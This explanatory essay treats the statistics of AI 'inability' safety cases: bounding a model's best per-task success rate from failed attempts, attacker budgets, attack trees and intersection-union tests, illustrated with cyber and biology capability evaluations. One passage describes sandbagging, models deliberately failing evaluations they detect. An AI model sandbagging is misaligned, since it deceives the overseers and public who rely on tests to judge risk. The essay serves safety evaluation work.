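# Bounding the highest success rate across tasks in claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

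## Inability claims and what failed attempts show about one task

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a power company's network, even with its safeguards removed and however a malicious user prompts or modifies it. Developers support such claims mainly with tests that the model fails. But a test suite usually contains many tasks, and a model that fails at almost all of them may still occasionally succeed at one, which can be enough for an attacker. Bounding the highest success rate across tasks means using the failed attempts to work out how high the model's success rate could still be on its best task. The method developed from an older problem in medical statistics, which is how to estimate the risk of a complication that no patient has had yet.

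### The form of the argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out the inability argument in the form that later authors adopted. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting; the aviation, rail and nuclear industries also write them. The paper sorts the arguments an AI developer can make into four kinds: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The inability argument depends least on the model's surroundings, since it should hold even for a model running on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

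An inability argument starts with a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. They list the strategies by which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. Each strategy involves threat-relevant tasks, which would help bring about the harm if completed. Nobody can safely test whether a model can develop a bioweapon, so the team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that failing them is evidence of inability at the real ones. Examples from Clymer and colleagues include answering a set of questions about bioweapon development and, for a model that might earn money and copy itself across the internet, opening an account on the gig-work site Mechanical Turk without help. The developers then train the model on demonstrations of the proxy tasks, to bring out whatever ability it has, and test it. If it still fails, they conclude that it could not carry out the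 strategies either.

That conclusion depends on three assumptions that the test results cannot establish: the training really drew out the ability, the model will not pick up new abilities after release, and the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates. Clymer and colleagues think the red team's inventiveness is hard to confirm, because attackers may find better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. To provide a margin of safety, they propose that the developer also test easier versions of the tasks, to show how far the model is from doing the dangerous ones.

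In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out the argument for cyberattacks. They begin with a risk model, which names an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Their proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, which are easy to grade because the solver either finds a string hidden in a target system or does not. A developer would test at least the easiest of the harmful attacks, on the reasoning that a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

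According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who cites capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument. The institute also thinks confidence in the argument should fall as a model's results approach the danger thresholds, because doubts about the tasks and the thresholds then begin to matter.

In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) divided the testing stage into steps. Evaluators map how the relevant capabilities depend on one another and write tasks that measure them. They then run the tasks, turn each result into a probability that the model can solve that task, and combine the probabilities into a judgement about the overall capability. More test runs cannot fix errors in the first two steps, such as leaving a capability off the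 map or writing tasks that do not resemble the real thing. Balesni and colleagues remark that, in practice, evaluators usually leave the probabilities implicit. Making the probability explicit for a single task takes a line or two of algebra, but most of the difficulty lies in combining probabilities across tasks.

### One task among fifty

A developer might base an inability claim on 50 proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and want to state with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below 1% on every one of them.

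An attempt is one independent run of the model on one task, which the evaluator scores as a success or a failure. The success rate of task i, written p_i, is the probability that a single attempt at it succeeds in a stated test set-up. A task counts as within reach if its success rate is at or above a threshold, p0. Here p0 is 1%, and whether that is low enough depends on the harm and on how often an attacker can try. There are K = 50 tasks, with n attempts at each. False clearance means declaring something out of reach when it is not, and alpha is the highest chance of it that the developer will accept, here 5%.

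The words "in a stated test set-up" matter because, as Kaur (2026) stresses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a measured rate depends on the model and on how the evaluators prompted it, scored its outputs and drew the sample. Changing any of these methods can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

### From failures to an upper bound

Pick one of the 50 tasks and suppose that its success rate is exactly p0. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 - p0, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 - p0)^n. At a rate of 1%, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. A hundred failures in a row are therefore poor evidence that the rate is below 1%, because a task sitting right at the threshold would produce them more than one time in three. To keep the chance of false clearance down to alpha, the developer needs enough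 attempts that

(1 - p0)^n = alpha,

which gives

n = ln(alpha) / ln(1 - p0) ≈ ln(1/alpha) / p0.

The approximation works because ln(1 - p0) is very close to -p0 when p0 is small. For a threshold of 1% and an alpha of 5%, the exact formula gives 298.07, so the developer needs 299 failures. For a threshold of 5%, 59 failures are enough at the same alpha. The developer does not need to test rates above the threshold separately, because a higher success rate makes an unbroken run of failures even less likely.

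The same equation also gives the largest success rate that n failures and no successes have not ruled out, which is 1 - alpha^(1/n). This is an upper bound, a value computed from test results that is at least the true rate with a stated confidence. Because ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the "rule of three".

| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
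|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 2,995 | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* They applied it to a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit on the risk of 3/167, or 1.8%. The known risk of the old agent was 0.15%, so the clean record did not show that the new agent was as safe as the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.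 Above 30 trials, the rule is within a percentage point of the exact figure, close to what Smith, Winkler and Fryback report in *The First Positive* (2000).

If some attempts succeed, the evaluator can use the exact Clopper-Pearson bound. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) defines this bound as the success rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of successes or fewer equals alpha. One success in 299 attempts raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. An inability claim needs only this one-sided bound, but statistical software often reports a two-sided interval by default, which splits alpha between its two ends. With no successes, the upper end of that interval is 1 - (alpha/2)^(1/n), so 299 failures give 1.2% instead of 1.0%.

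### Reading the bound

The 95% describes the procedure. If the developer cleared every task that produced 299 straight failures, a task with a true success rate of 1% would be cleared about one time in twenty. This does not mean that this particular task has a 95% probability of having a rate below 1%. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a view of how likely the various rates were before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reanalysed the data on the 167 patients using a prior centred on the old agent's known risk. They found a 95% probability that the new agent's risk was below 0.11%, far under the 1.8% given by the rule of three. For AI models, it is not obvious where a trustworthy prior would come from.

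The bound is also not a best estimate, and treating it as one can understate a risk. Winkler and colleagues describe the newborn daughter of one of them, who tested positive for a rare disorder after the same screening test had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using their own estimate of that rate put it at 5.3%. The seemingly cautious bound made the danger look smaller because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result more likely to be false.

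A run of n failures also gives little information about success rates much smaller than 1/n. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) treats 1/n as the resolution of a test, since a problem with a lower pass rate will probably appear to have a rate of zero. The study therefore used at least 16,384 samples per problem from each model. Tests for unsafe answers have the same limitation. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), estimated rates of unsafe answers started near zero with few samples per prompt and settled at higher values only after moderate numbers of repeats. Kaur calculates that a run of 520 trials without a harmful output is 0.77 times as likely at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates. The same run would comfortably support a claim that the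 rate is below 1%.

### When the bound fails

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the attempts are independent. Suppose one in ten phrasings of the instructions gives the model a 10% success rate at a task, and the rest give it no chance. Averaged over phrasings, the success rate is 1%. An evaluator who picks a new phrasing at random for each of 299 attempts has a 5% chance of seeing only failures, as the formula predicts, but one who picks a single phrasing at random and repeats it 299 times has a 90% chance. The repeated attempts share a cause of failure, so together they provide little more evidence than one attempt. A broken tool or misconfigured test server that spoils every run causes the same problem.

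The formula also assumes that the success rate is constant. If the attempts are independent but their rates differ, the bound still holds for the average rate, which may be the wrong quantity. For example, if an evaluator makes 150 attempts with a poor prompt and 149 with a good one, and all of them fail, the 299 attempts together bound the average rate at 1%. But an attacker will settle on the good prompt, and the 149 attempts made with it bound its success rate at only 2%.

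The bound covers a real attacker's success rate only if the tested set-up, including its tools, is as good as the attacker's. Goemans and colleagues use the term "prosaic underelicitation" for the ordinary way this condition fails, in which evaluators do not try hard enough to bring out what the model can do. How hard they must try depends on the attacker they have in mind. For the most sophisticated attackers, they must give the model tools such as a web browser, build scaffolding and fine-tune the model on relevant data. They must then revise all of this on separate practice tasks until the avoidable failures stop and further work gains little. Even then, a state may hold private data, such as a collection of undisclosed software vulnerabilities, that would train the model better than anything the evaluators have.

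Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, invalidates the bound completely. A model that chooses to fail will do so whatever its ability, so 30,000 such failures are no better evidence of inability than 299. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging a hypothetical problem and thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. By July 2026, Kaur treated it as a real problem, writing that models can underperform strategically on evaluations they detect.

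Balesni and colleagues say a developer can address the worry by showing that the model is incapable of sandbagging, monitoring it for signs that it intends to sandbag, or preventing it from doing so. The main proposal for prevention is to fine-tune the model on examples of the best possible performance, which should make it hard to feign inability at similar tasks. But the test can still understate what the model can do. In their example, all the demonstrations solve physics problems by algebra, while the model is much better at solving them by simulation, so the training steers it away from its strongest method.

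If the attempts on the 50 tasks are independent, the set-up is fixed and at least as good as an attacker's, and the model is trying to succeed, then 299 straight failures are enough to support an inability claim about one task. Testing all 50 this way takes 14,950 attempts.

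## Why danger can depend on the most solvable task

Those 14,950 attempts are worth making only if one solvable task among the 50 would make the model dangerous. If danger depended on the average success rate across tasks, the developer could pool the results, and roughly 299 failures in all, about six per task, would be enough. Which rate matters depends on what an attacker needs. Some attacks need only one success at any task, while others need every step to succeed. When many people are trying, the total number of attempts can matter more than how well any one attacker does.

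### When any one task is enough

Suppose that completing any one of the K tasks gives an attacker what they want, such as a way into a network. They have m attempts in total and make m_i of them at task i. They come away with nothing only if every attempt fails, so their chance of at least one success is

1 - (1 - p_1)^(m_1) × ... × (1 - p_K)^(m_K).

Replacing every success rate in this expression with the maximum rate, p_max, cannot lower the result. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is therefore at most 1 - (1 - p_max)^m, however they divide the attempts. They reach this maximum by making every attempt on the most solvable task. Switching tasks after failures cannot improve on it, because the next attempt still succeeds with probability at most p_max.

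The average success rate is not a substitute for the maximum. A model that succeeds 0.02% of the time on each of 50 tasks has the same average as one that succeeds 1% of the time on one task and never on the other 49. An attacker with 100 attempts has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once with the first model, but about a 63% chance with the second if they use every attempt on the task it can solve.

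But the attacker has a 63% chance only if they know which task to try. If they spread the 100 attempts evenly, two to a task, their chance with the second model drops to 2%, in line with the average rate. The maximum rate is therefore the right one for an attacker who knows which task is most solvable, and the average rate for one who has no idea. Real searches fall somewhere in between. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe about a thousand runs in which Anthropic's model looked for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they add that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". They did have some guidance, since the model first ranked the files by how likely each was to contain a bug, and the team started with the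 most promising.

A safety claim is also weak if it depends on people not knowing which task the model is good at. Once someone finds that task, they can tell others, who will start with it.

A model can be plainly dangerous even when its average success rate is very low. In the same tests, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software, and it took full control of the program in ten fully patched targets, or about 0.14% of runs.

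### From the attacker's budget to a threshold

The bound can also be turned round to find the threshold. If the developer wants to keep the attacker's chance of any success down to r, the threshold has to satisfy 1 - (1 - p0)^m = r, which gives

p0 = 1 - (1 - r)^(1/m).

If an attacker has 100 attempts and r is 5%, p0 is about 0.05%, a twentieth of the 1% in the running example. A 1% threshold keeps the chance of at least one success below 5% only if the attacker has five attempts or fewer.

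Putting this threshold into the earlier formula for the number of straight failures gives

n = m × ln(alpha) / ln(1 - r).

When alpha and r are both 5%, the developer needs about 58 times as many attempts at each task as the attacker can make, regardless of how many that is.

| Attacker's attempts | Threshold | Failures needed per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 5 | 1.02% | 293 |
| 10 | 0.51% | 585 |
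| 100 | 0.051% | 5,841 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 58,404 |

The multiple is so large because a task at the threshold gives the attacker only a 5% chance of a success, while the developer's test must have a 95% chance of producing one. The multiple would fall to 4.3 if the developer accepted an r of 50%, and rise to 298 at an r of 1%. At an r of 5%, testing the 50 tasks against an attacker with 100 attempts takes 292,050 attempts instead of 14,950.

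Attackers usually have a limited amount of money, so the number of attempts they can make depends on the price of a run. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report an expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. Irregular, which tests AI models for hacking ability, gives two examples from its own challenges. On one that involves a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run. That is $224 per success, which almost anyone could afford despite the low success rate. On another, which involves moving through a network and exploiting a known vulnerability, the success rate was 4.16% at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success.

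The task with the lower success rate is cheaper to solve. When the cost per attempt differs between tasks, an attacker with little money will therefore look for the highest success rate per dollar, and each task needs its own threshold. A budget of $1,000 buys 262 attempts at the cryptographic challenge, which requires a threshold of about 0.02%, but only 24 at the network challenge, where about 0.2% is low enough. Testing either task costs the developer about 58 times the attacker's budget, or around $58,000.

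An expected cost is an average, so an attacker who spends exactly the expected $224 on the cryptographic challenge has about a 64% chance of success. The measure also can't be calculated without at least one success. Irregular regards a task that the model never solves as a likely limit of its capability, and asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since spending $10,000 without a success is much stronger evidence of a limit than spending $2. If every run costs the same, the zero-success bound implies with 95% confidence that the expected cost per success is at least a third of the money spent on a long series of failures. That lower bound is about $3,300 after $10,000 of failures, but only about $130 after a hundred failures at $3.81 each.

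A bound on the success rate gives less assurance as prices fall. Irregular expects that a challenge costing $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. The same budget would then buy ten times as many attempts, and a threshold that had been low enough would be ten times too high.

Irregular makes an exception for operations in which a failed attempt has serious consequences. A state-backed group that fails against a particular live system may alert the defenders, provoke a political response or permanently lose access. The relevant measure is therefore its chance of success in the few attempts it can risk. In the formula this is a small m, which permits a higher threshold, although the harm from such an attack may justify a much lower r. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that attackers may get only one chance to use an exploit,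 the code that takes advantage of a flaw. But a group with its own copy of the target software can let the model fail hundreds of times unnoticed while building the exploit, so the small m applies only to the part of the attack that touches the live system.

### When an attack needs every step

Many attacks require several different successes. Security analysts draw them as attack trees, with the attacker's goal at the root and single actions at the leaves. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. The thief can either steal a notebook or both intercept transactions and exploit weak encryption. An OR in the tree means any one branch is enough, and an AND means the attacker needs all of them.

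*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives a tree of this shape with probabilities of 7% for the notebook attack, and 95% and 1% for the two steps of the other attack. The notebook attack is more likely to succeed, because the other attack requires both steps and so has a probability of only 0.95%. The highest probability among the leaves is 95%, but a thief who can do only that step gains nothing, so judging the tree by its most solvable step would raise a false alarm.

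Multiplying the success rates along a path is correct if a single failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but often it doesn't. Suppose a path has three steps with success rates of 50%, 20% and 1%. An attacker who must restart after every failure will need 1,000 runs on average, since the product is 0.1%. An attacker who keeps their progress and retries only the failed step will need an average of 2 + 5 + 100 = 107 attempts, nearly all of them at the weakest step.

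If an attacker can retry, their chance of completing a path is limited by the step with the lowest success rate. The attacker also chooses the path, so the developer has to bound q, the largest of these lowest rates over all paths. Every path contains at least one step with a success rate of q or less, and the attacker must complete that step to finish. With m attempts, their chance is therefore at most 1 - (1 - q)^m, which is the earlier bound with q in place of p_max. The thresholds in the table still apply, but testing takes less work because the developer needs to show a low enough success rate at only one step on each path. For example, if the model fails 5,841 times in a row at any one necessary step of a ten-step attack, that is enough under these thresholds to rule out the attack for an attacker with 100 attempts.

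Success rates on isolated tasks, even when multiplied together, are not a safe guide to whether a model can complete a whole attack. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on both isolated tasks and a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time, but finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in only 3 of 10 attempts, completing 22 steps on average. If every step had been as hard as an expert task and the model had had one try at each, it would have finished about once in 24,000 attempts. Most of the steps must have been easier than that, or the model recovered from its failures within a run.

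If a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability relies on the model failing one step, the claim no longer holds once a later version can complete that step, which may happen soon. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. The Decoder reports that a later version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete both simulations.

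There is similar evidence from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those who could use AI models, 68.8% grew and maintained human cells, but only 5.2% completed the core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Participants had unlimited tries, so these figures are the shares of people who ever succeeded, not success rates per attempt. They still show that success on the easiest step can be far more common than success on the whole sequence. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating results from mid-2025 models and novice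 users as a worst case.

A novice needs help with nearly every step of an attack, but a more skilled attacker needs the model only for the steps they cannot do themselves. If a criminal can already write convincing phishing messages and move through a network but cannot find new vulnerabilities, the danger depends on the model's success rate at finding them. For almost any hard step, there may be an attacker who can do all the others. A developer who does not know who will use the model must therefore fall back on its highest success rate across all the steps that some plausible attacker cannot do.

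Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger is that AI will sharply cut the cost of stages that have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups, such as finding an unknown vulnerability, which can take an expert months. To choose what to test, they drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and asked experts which stages cost attackers most. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges: 6 of the 10 easiest, 4 of the 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of the 12 hard ones. For a criminal stuck at a hard stage, the model's success on one hard challenge matters more than its overall success rate of 22%.

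### When many people try many tasks

Many attacks can succeed even when each attacker's chance of success is low. If attackers together make a_i attempts at task i, and each attempt succeeds with probability p_i, the expected number of successes is a_1 p_1 + ... + a_K p_K. When every task gets the same number of attempts, this is proportional to the sum of the success rates, which is K times the average rate.

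Two models with the same maximum success rate can produce very different numbers of successes. Suppose one model has a 0.05% success rate at one of 50 tasks and zero at the rest, while another has a 0.05% success rate at each of the 50. If attackers make 2,000 attempts at each task, they will average one success with the first model and 50 with the second.

A bound on the maximum rate still limits the total, since M attempts worldwide produce at most M × p_max successes on average. But a threshold derived from one attacker's budget is far too high when there are many attackers. A maximum success rate of 0.051% limits one attacker with 100 attempts to a 5% chance of success, but about 50 out of a thousand such attackers could succeed. Holding the chance that any of them succeeds to 5% would take some 5.8 million consecutive failures per task, which is more trials than any developer will run.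 For harms that society can absorb in small numbers, such as most fraud, it makes more sense to estimate the expected damage.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the harm from nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. All four factors contribute to the added risk from AI in their models, and none dominates. An AI model could therefore raise the total harm by drawing in more attackers or letting them work faster, even if its success rate at every task stayed the same. Murray and colleagues consider their exact figures too uncertain to base decisions on, but this conclusion follows from the multiplication alone.

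Their models also show why the developer must count attempts rather than attacks. If an attacker can use only one of several techniques in an attack, the chance of success is the best technique's success rate. If the attacker can use them all, each technique adds to that chance. With 50 independent techniques that each work 1% of the time, an attack limited to one technique succeeds 1% of the time, while an attack that uses all 50 makes 50 attempts and succeeds about 39% of the time.

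### How safety cases combine risks

The template by Goemans and colleagues combines several of these structures in one argument. For familiar kinds of cyberattack, the developer lists risk models and must show that each one poses no unacceptable risk. The overall claim fails if the developer cannot show this for even one risk model, just as one solvable task is enough to create danger when an attacker can choose among tasks. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch an argument of the same form in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, where the developer lists capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model has crossed none of them.

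Within a single risk model, an attacker generally has to succeed at every step. Goemans and colleagues give an example in which an attacker must find vulnerabilities and then exploit them, with a suite of proxy tasks for each step. They consider the tasks adequate if falling short on either suite implies that the risk model is of no concern. The overall argument therefore depends on the risk model whose hardest step is most solvable.

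Each suite, however, has a single performance threshold, set by comparison with people of known skill. If the score is an average over the suite's tasks, a model could stay below the threshold and still solve one task reliably. Goemans and colleagues say the argument could fail if combined scores don't capture the full range of what a model can do in the real world, which is a related problem.

They mostly assume that individually acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total, and they state this in a footnote to a simplified example. In the full template, it becomes a claim about all the major areas of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, and they expect developers to support it with assessments by outside parties such as governments. The assumption can fail badly. If 50 independent risk models each carried a 1% chance of disaster a year, the chance of at least one disaster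 in a year would be 39%.

Testing alone could not establish a strict limit on the total. One illustrative target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event that kills at least a thousand people. Even if attackers made only one attempt a year and every success led to such an event, supporting that figure would take about 30 million consecutive failures in testing. The rest of the assurance would have to come from other evidence, for example that few people would try or that they would fail at other steps. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative standard instead, because they say nobody can yet evaluate numerical ones reliably.

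### The highest danger level detected

Another way of taking a maximum ranks tasks by how much harm they would enable. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place dangers on a scale of severity, y. A model has a true level, y_t, which is the worst it can do. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test detected the capability. Because tests miss things, the estimate tends to be too low. If h(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

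exp(-∫ h(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

This is also the probability of failing to detect that a model has passed a danger threshold at y. Bova and colleagues compare two testing programmes, one with four times the detection rate of the other. The threshold is at level 5, and both detection rates drop sharply beyond level 6, as they might if nobody had built tests for more severe dangers. By the time a model reaches level 10, there is about a 10% chance that the better programme has failed to detect that it passed the threshold, and about a 40% chance for the weaker one.

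This maximum ranks tasks by danger rather than by success rate. Suppose a model completes a mildly dangerous task in 90% of attempts and a catastrophic one in 0.5%. The maximum rate is 90%, from the mild task. The highest danger level is that of the catastrophic task, but an evaluator who runs that task 20 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing a success, and will probably report the mild level. The estimate uses successes to put a lower bound on danger, but a claim of inability needs an upper bound, which comes from failures. Bova and colleagues leave estimating what a model cannot do to later work.

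Evaluators already score some tests this way. For ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine, Cheng and colleagues report the highest tier of control that a model reached in three trials. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but a model that missed a tier in all three trials could still have a success rate as high as 63% at that tier, by the 95% bound.

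An inability claim should account for severity in the choice of threshold. A developer can set a lower r, and so a lower p0, for tasks that would lead to worse harm.

### Whether one solved proxy task shows danger

A fair objection to using the maximum is that a model may solve a proxy task without being able to cause harm. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it was still unclear whether this would help a novice in the laboratory. In the trial that followed, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core sequence than those without it. Treating a single solved virology question as proof of danger would therefore have raised a false alarm.

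Averaging does not solve this problem. A task's success rate should count only if completing the task would help an attacker, and failures at 49 other tasks do not make that help any less useful. An average is also easy to lower. Adding 50 tasks that the model cannot do to the original 50 halves the average without reducing the danger, whereas the maximum stays the same. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to pick tasks at which the model performs poorly.

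The objection does call for a better set of tasks. If the likely attackers lack only one step, the developer should test that step. If they lack most steps, the developer can test the whole chain as one task. In the virus trial, the relevant result would then be the 5.2% who finished the core sequence, not the 68.8% who grew cells. The test environment also matters. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute draws conclusions only about small, weakly defended systems.

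A developer can manipulate a maximum too, by leaving out a task or by declaring it irrelevant after the model has solved it. The developer should therefore write down before testing what success at each task would mean, and let outsiders check the list, as Goemans and colleagues suggest.

A single scoring mistake can also change the maximum, so evaluators have to examine a lone success closely. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities, Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 captured the flag in 36 tasks but used the intended vulnerability in only 15 of them. Whether the other 21 count depends on the claim. They are not evidence that the model can exploit the intended vulnerabilities, but the model still ran code where it had no permission to, which would be useful to an attacker whichever flaw made it possible.

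## From the average to the maximum: testing that every task is below the threshold

Suppose the developer makes six attempts at each of the 50 tasks and the model fails all 300. The 95% upper bound on the average success rate is then 0.99%, just under the threshold, which would be enough if only the average mattered. But each task has had only six attempts, and a model that solves a task 39% of the time will still fail it six times in a row about one time in twenty. The results therefore do not rule out a maximum rate of 39%.

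Both figures come from the formula 1 - alpha^(1/n), where n is 300 attempts for the average and 6 for the maximum. The 50 tasks are unlikely to all have the same success rate, but the pooled bound still holds for their average.

### Pooling the attempts

If all the attempts are independent, the probability that the model fails n attempts at each of K tasks is

[(1 - p_1) × (1 - p_2) × ... × (1 - p_K)]^n.

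Among sets of K positive numbers with the same mean, the product is largest when the numbers are all equal. The numbers in the brackets are failure probabilities, and their mean is 1 - p_avg, where p_avg is the average rate. Their product is therefore at most (1 - p_avg)^K, and the probability of failing every attempt is at most

(1 - p_avg)^(nK).

This is also the probability of nK failures in a row at a single task with success rate p_avg. If the average rate were 1% or more, 300 failures in a row would have a probability of at most 0.99^300, or 4.9%, however much the rates differed between tasks.

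Differences between tasks make the bound more conservative. If every task has a success rate of 1%, the model fails all 300 attempts with probability 4.9%. If one task has a success rate of 50% and the others have a rate of zero, the average is still 1%, but the probability drops to 1.6%, because the model rarely fails all six attempts at the solvable task.

The pooled bound also works when some attempts succeed. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, show that the usual Clopper-Pearson upper bound, calculated from the total number of successes, remains valid for the average at ordinary confidence levels, with exceptions only when nearly every attempt succeeds. The corresponding lower bound is slightly too high when there is exactly one success, although several published papers had claimed it was valid. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple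 Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, give bounds that they prove are the tightest possible among those that use only the total count and rise with it. To say more about the most solvable task, the developer has to look at the tasks separately.

### What the average leaves open

Across K tasks, the maximum success rate is at least the average and at most K times the average. It equals the average when the model has the same success rate on every task, and K times the average when the model can solve only one task. A bound of 0.99% on the average of 50 tasks therefore only guarantees that the maximum is below about 50%.

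Accounting for the six attempts at each task lowers this bound to 39%, and no valid method can do better without further assumptions. If one task had a success rate just under 39.3% and the other 49 had rates of zero, the model would fail all 300 attempts, as observed, slightly more than 5% of the time, so a 95% bound can't exclude this case.

Adding tasks widens the gap between the bound on the average and the bound on the maximum. With 500 tasks and six attempts at each, if all 3,000 attempts failed, the bound on the average would fall to 0.1%, while the bound on the maximum would stay at 39%. A developer who reports the total number of failures without the number of attempts per task gives almost no information about the maximum.

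### The all-tasks claim as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test starts with a null hypothesis, the statement that stands unless the data contradict it strongly enough. For the all-tasks claim, the null hypothesis is that at least one of the 50 tasks has a success rate of 1% or more. The alternative is that every rate is below 1%. False clearance means rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true.

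The choice of null hypothesis matters because a developer could avoid rejecting the hypothesis that a model is harmless by barely testing it. If the null hypothesis is instead that the model is dangerous, a developer who runs too few attempts cannot claim that it lacks the capability.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, applied the same approach to quality control. A buyer wants to know whether a product meets every standard, and the null hypothesis is that it misses at least one. Berger calls the chance of accepting a bad product the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For an inability claim, the consumer's risk is the chance of false clearance, which falls on the public, and the producer's risk is the chance of a false alarm, which falls on the developer.

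His procedure later became known as the intersection-union test. Applied to the 50 tasks, it has three steps:

1. For each task, take as the null hypothesis that this task's own success rate is at least p0.
2. Test each of these hypotheses at level alpha. In the example, the developer makes 299 attempts at the task, and it passes if they all fail.
3. Make the all-tasks claim only if all 50 tasks pass.

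The intersection-union test gets its name from its overall null hypothesis, which is a union because it is true if at least one task reaches the threshold, and from the results that permit the claim, which are an intersection because every task has to pass. In the example, the claim therefore requires the 14,950 failures calculated earlier.

### Why 50 tests need no correction

We can test the claim that every task is below the threshold without making each individual test stricter, and Berger's proof of this takes only a few lines. Readers familiar with multiple comparisons will expect a correction to be necessary, because fifty tests, each with a 5% chance of error, offer many chances to go wrong, and stricter tests are the standard remedy.

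Suppose the claim would be false. Then at least one task, which we can call task j, has a success rate of p0 or more. The developer makes the claim only if every task passes, and that includes task j. So

P(all 50 tasks pass) ≤ P(task j passes) ≤ alpha.

The first inequality holds because the 50 tasks can't all pass unless task j does. The second holds because the developer tested task j at level alpha. Requiring the other 49 tasks to pass too can only lower the chance of a false claim.

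The proof does not multiply probabilities across tasks, so the results on different tasks need not be independent. For example, an evaluator might draw a random phrasing of the instructions for each round of testing and use it for all 50 tasks in that round. Successes on different tasks would then tend to occur in the same rounds, because a good phrasing helps with many tasks at once. The test for each task requires only that the 299 attempts at that task be independent of one another, which they would still be.

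### The worst case

The proof shows that the chance of false clearance is at most alpha, but not whether it is usually far lower. Berger's second theorem shows that the chance does reach alpha under mild conditions, which the usual one-sided tests of proportions meet. This happens when one parameter just fails its standard and all the others are very good.

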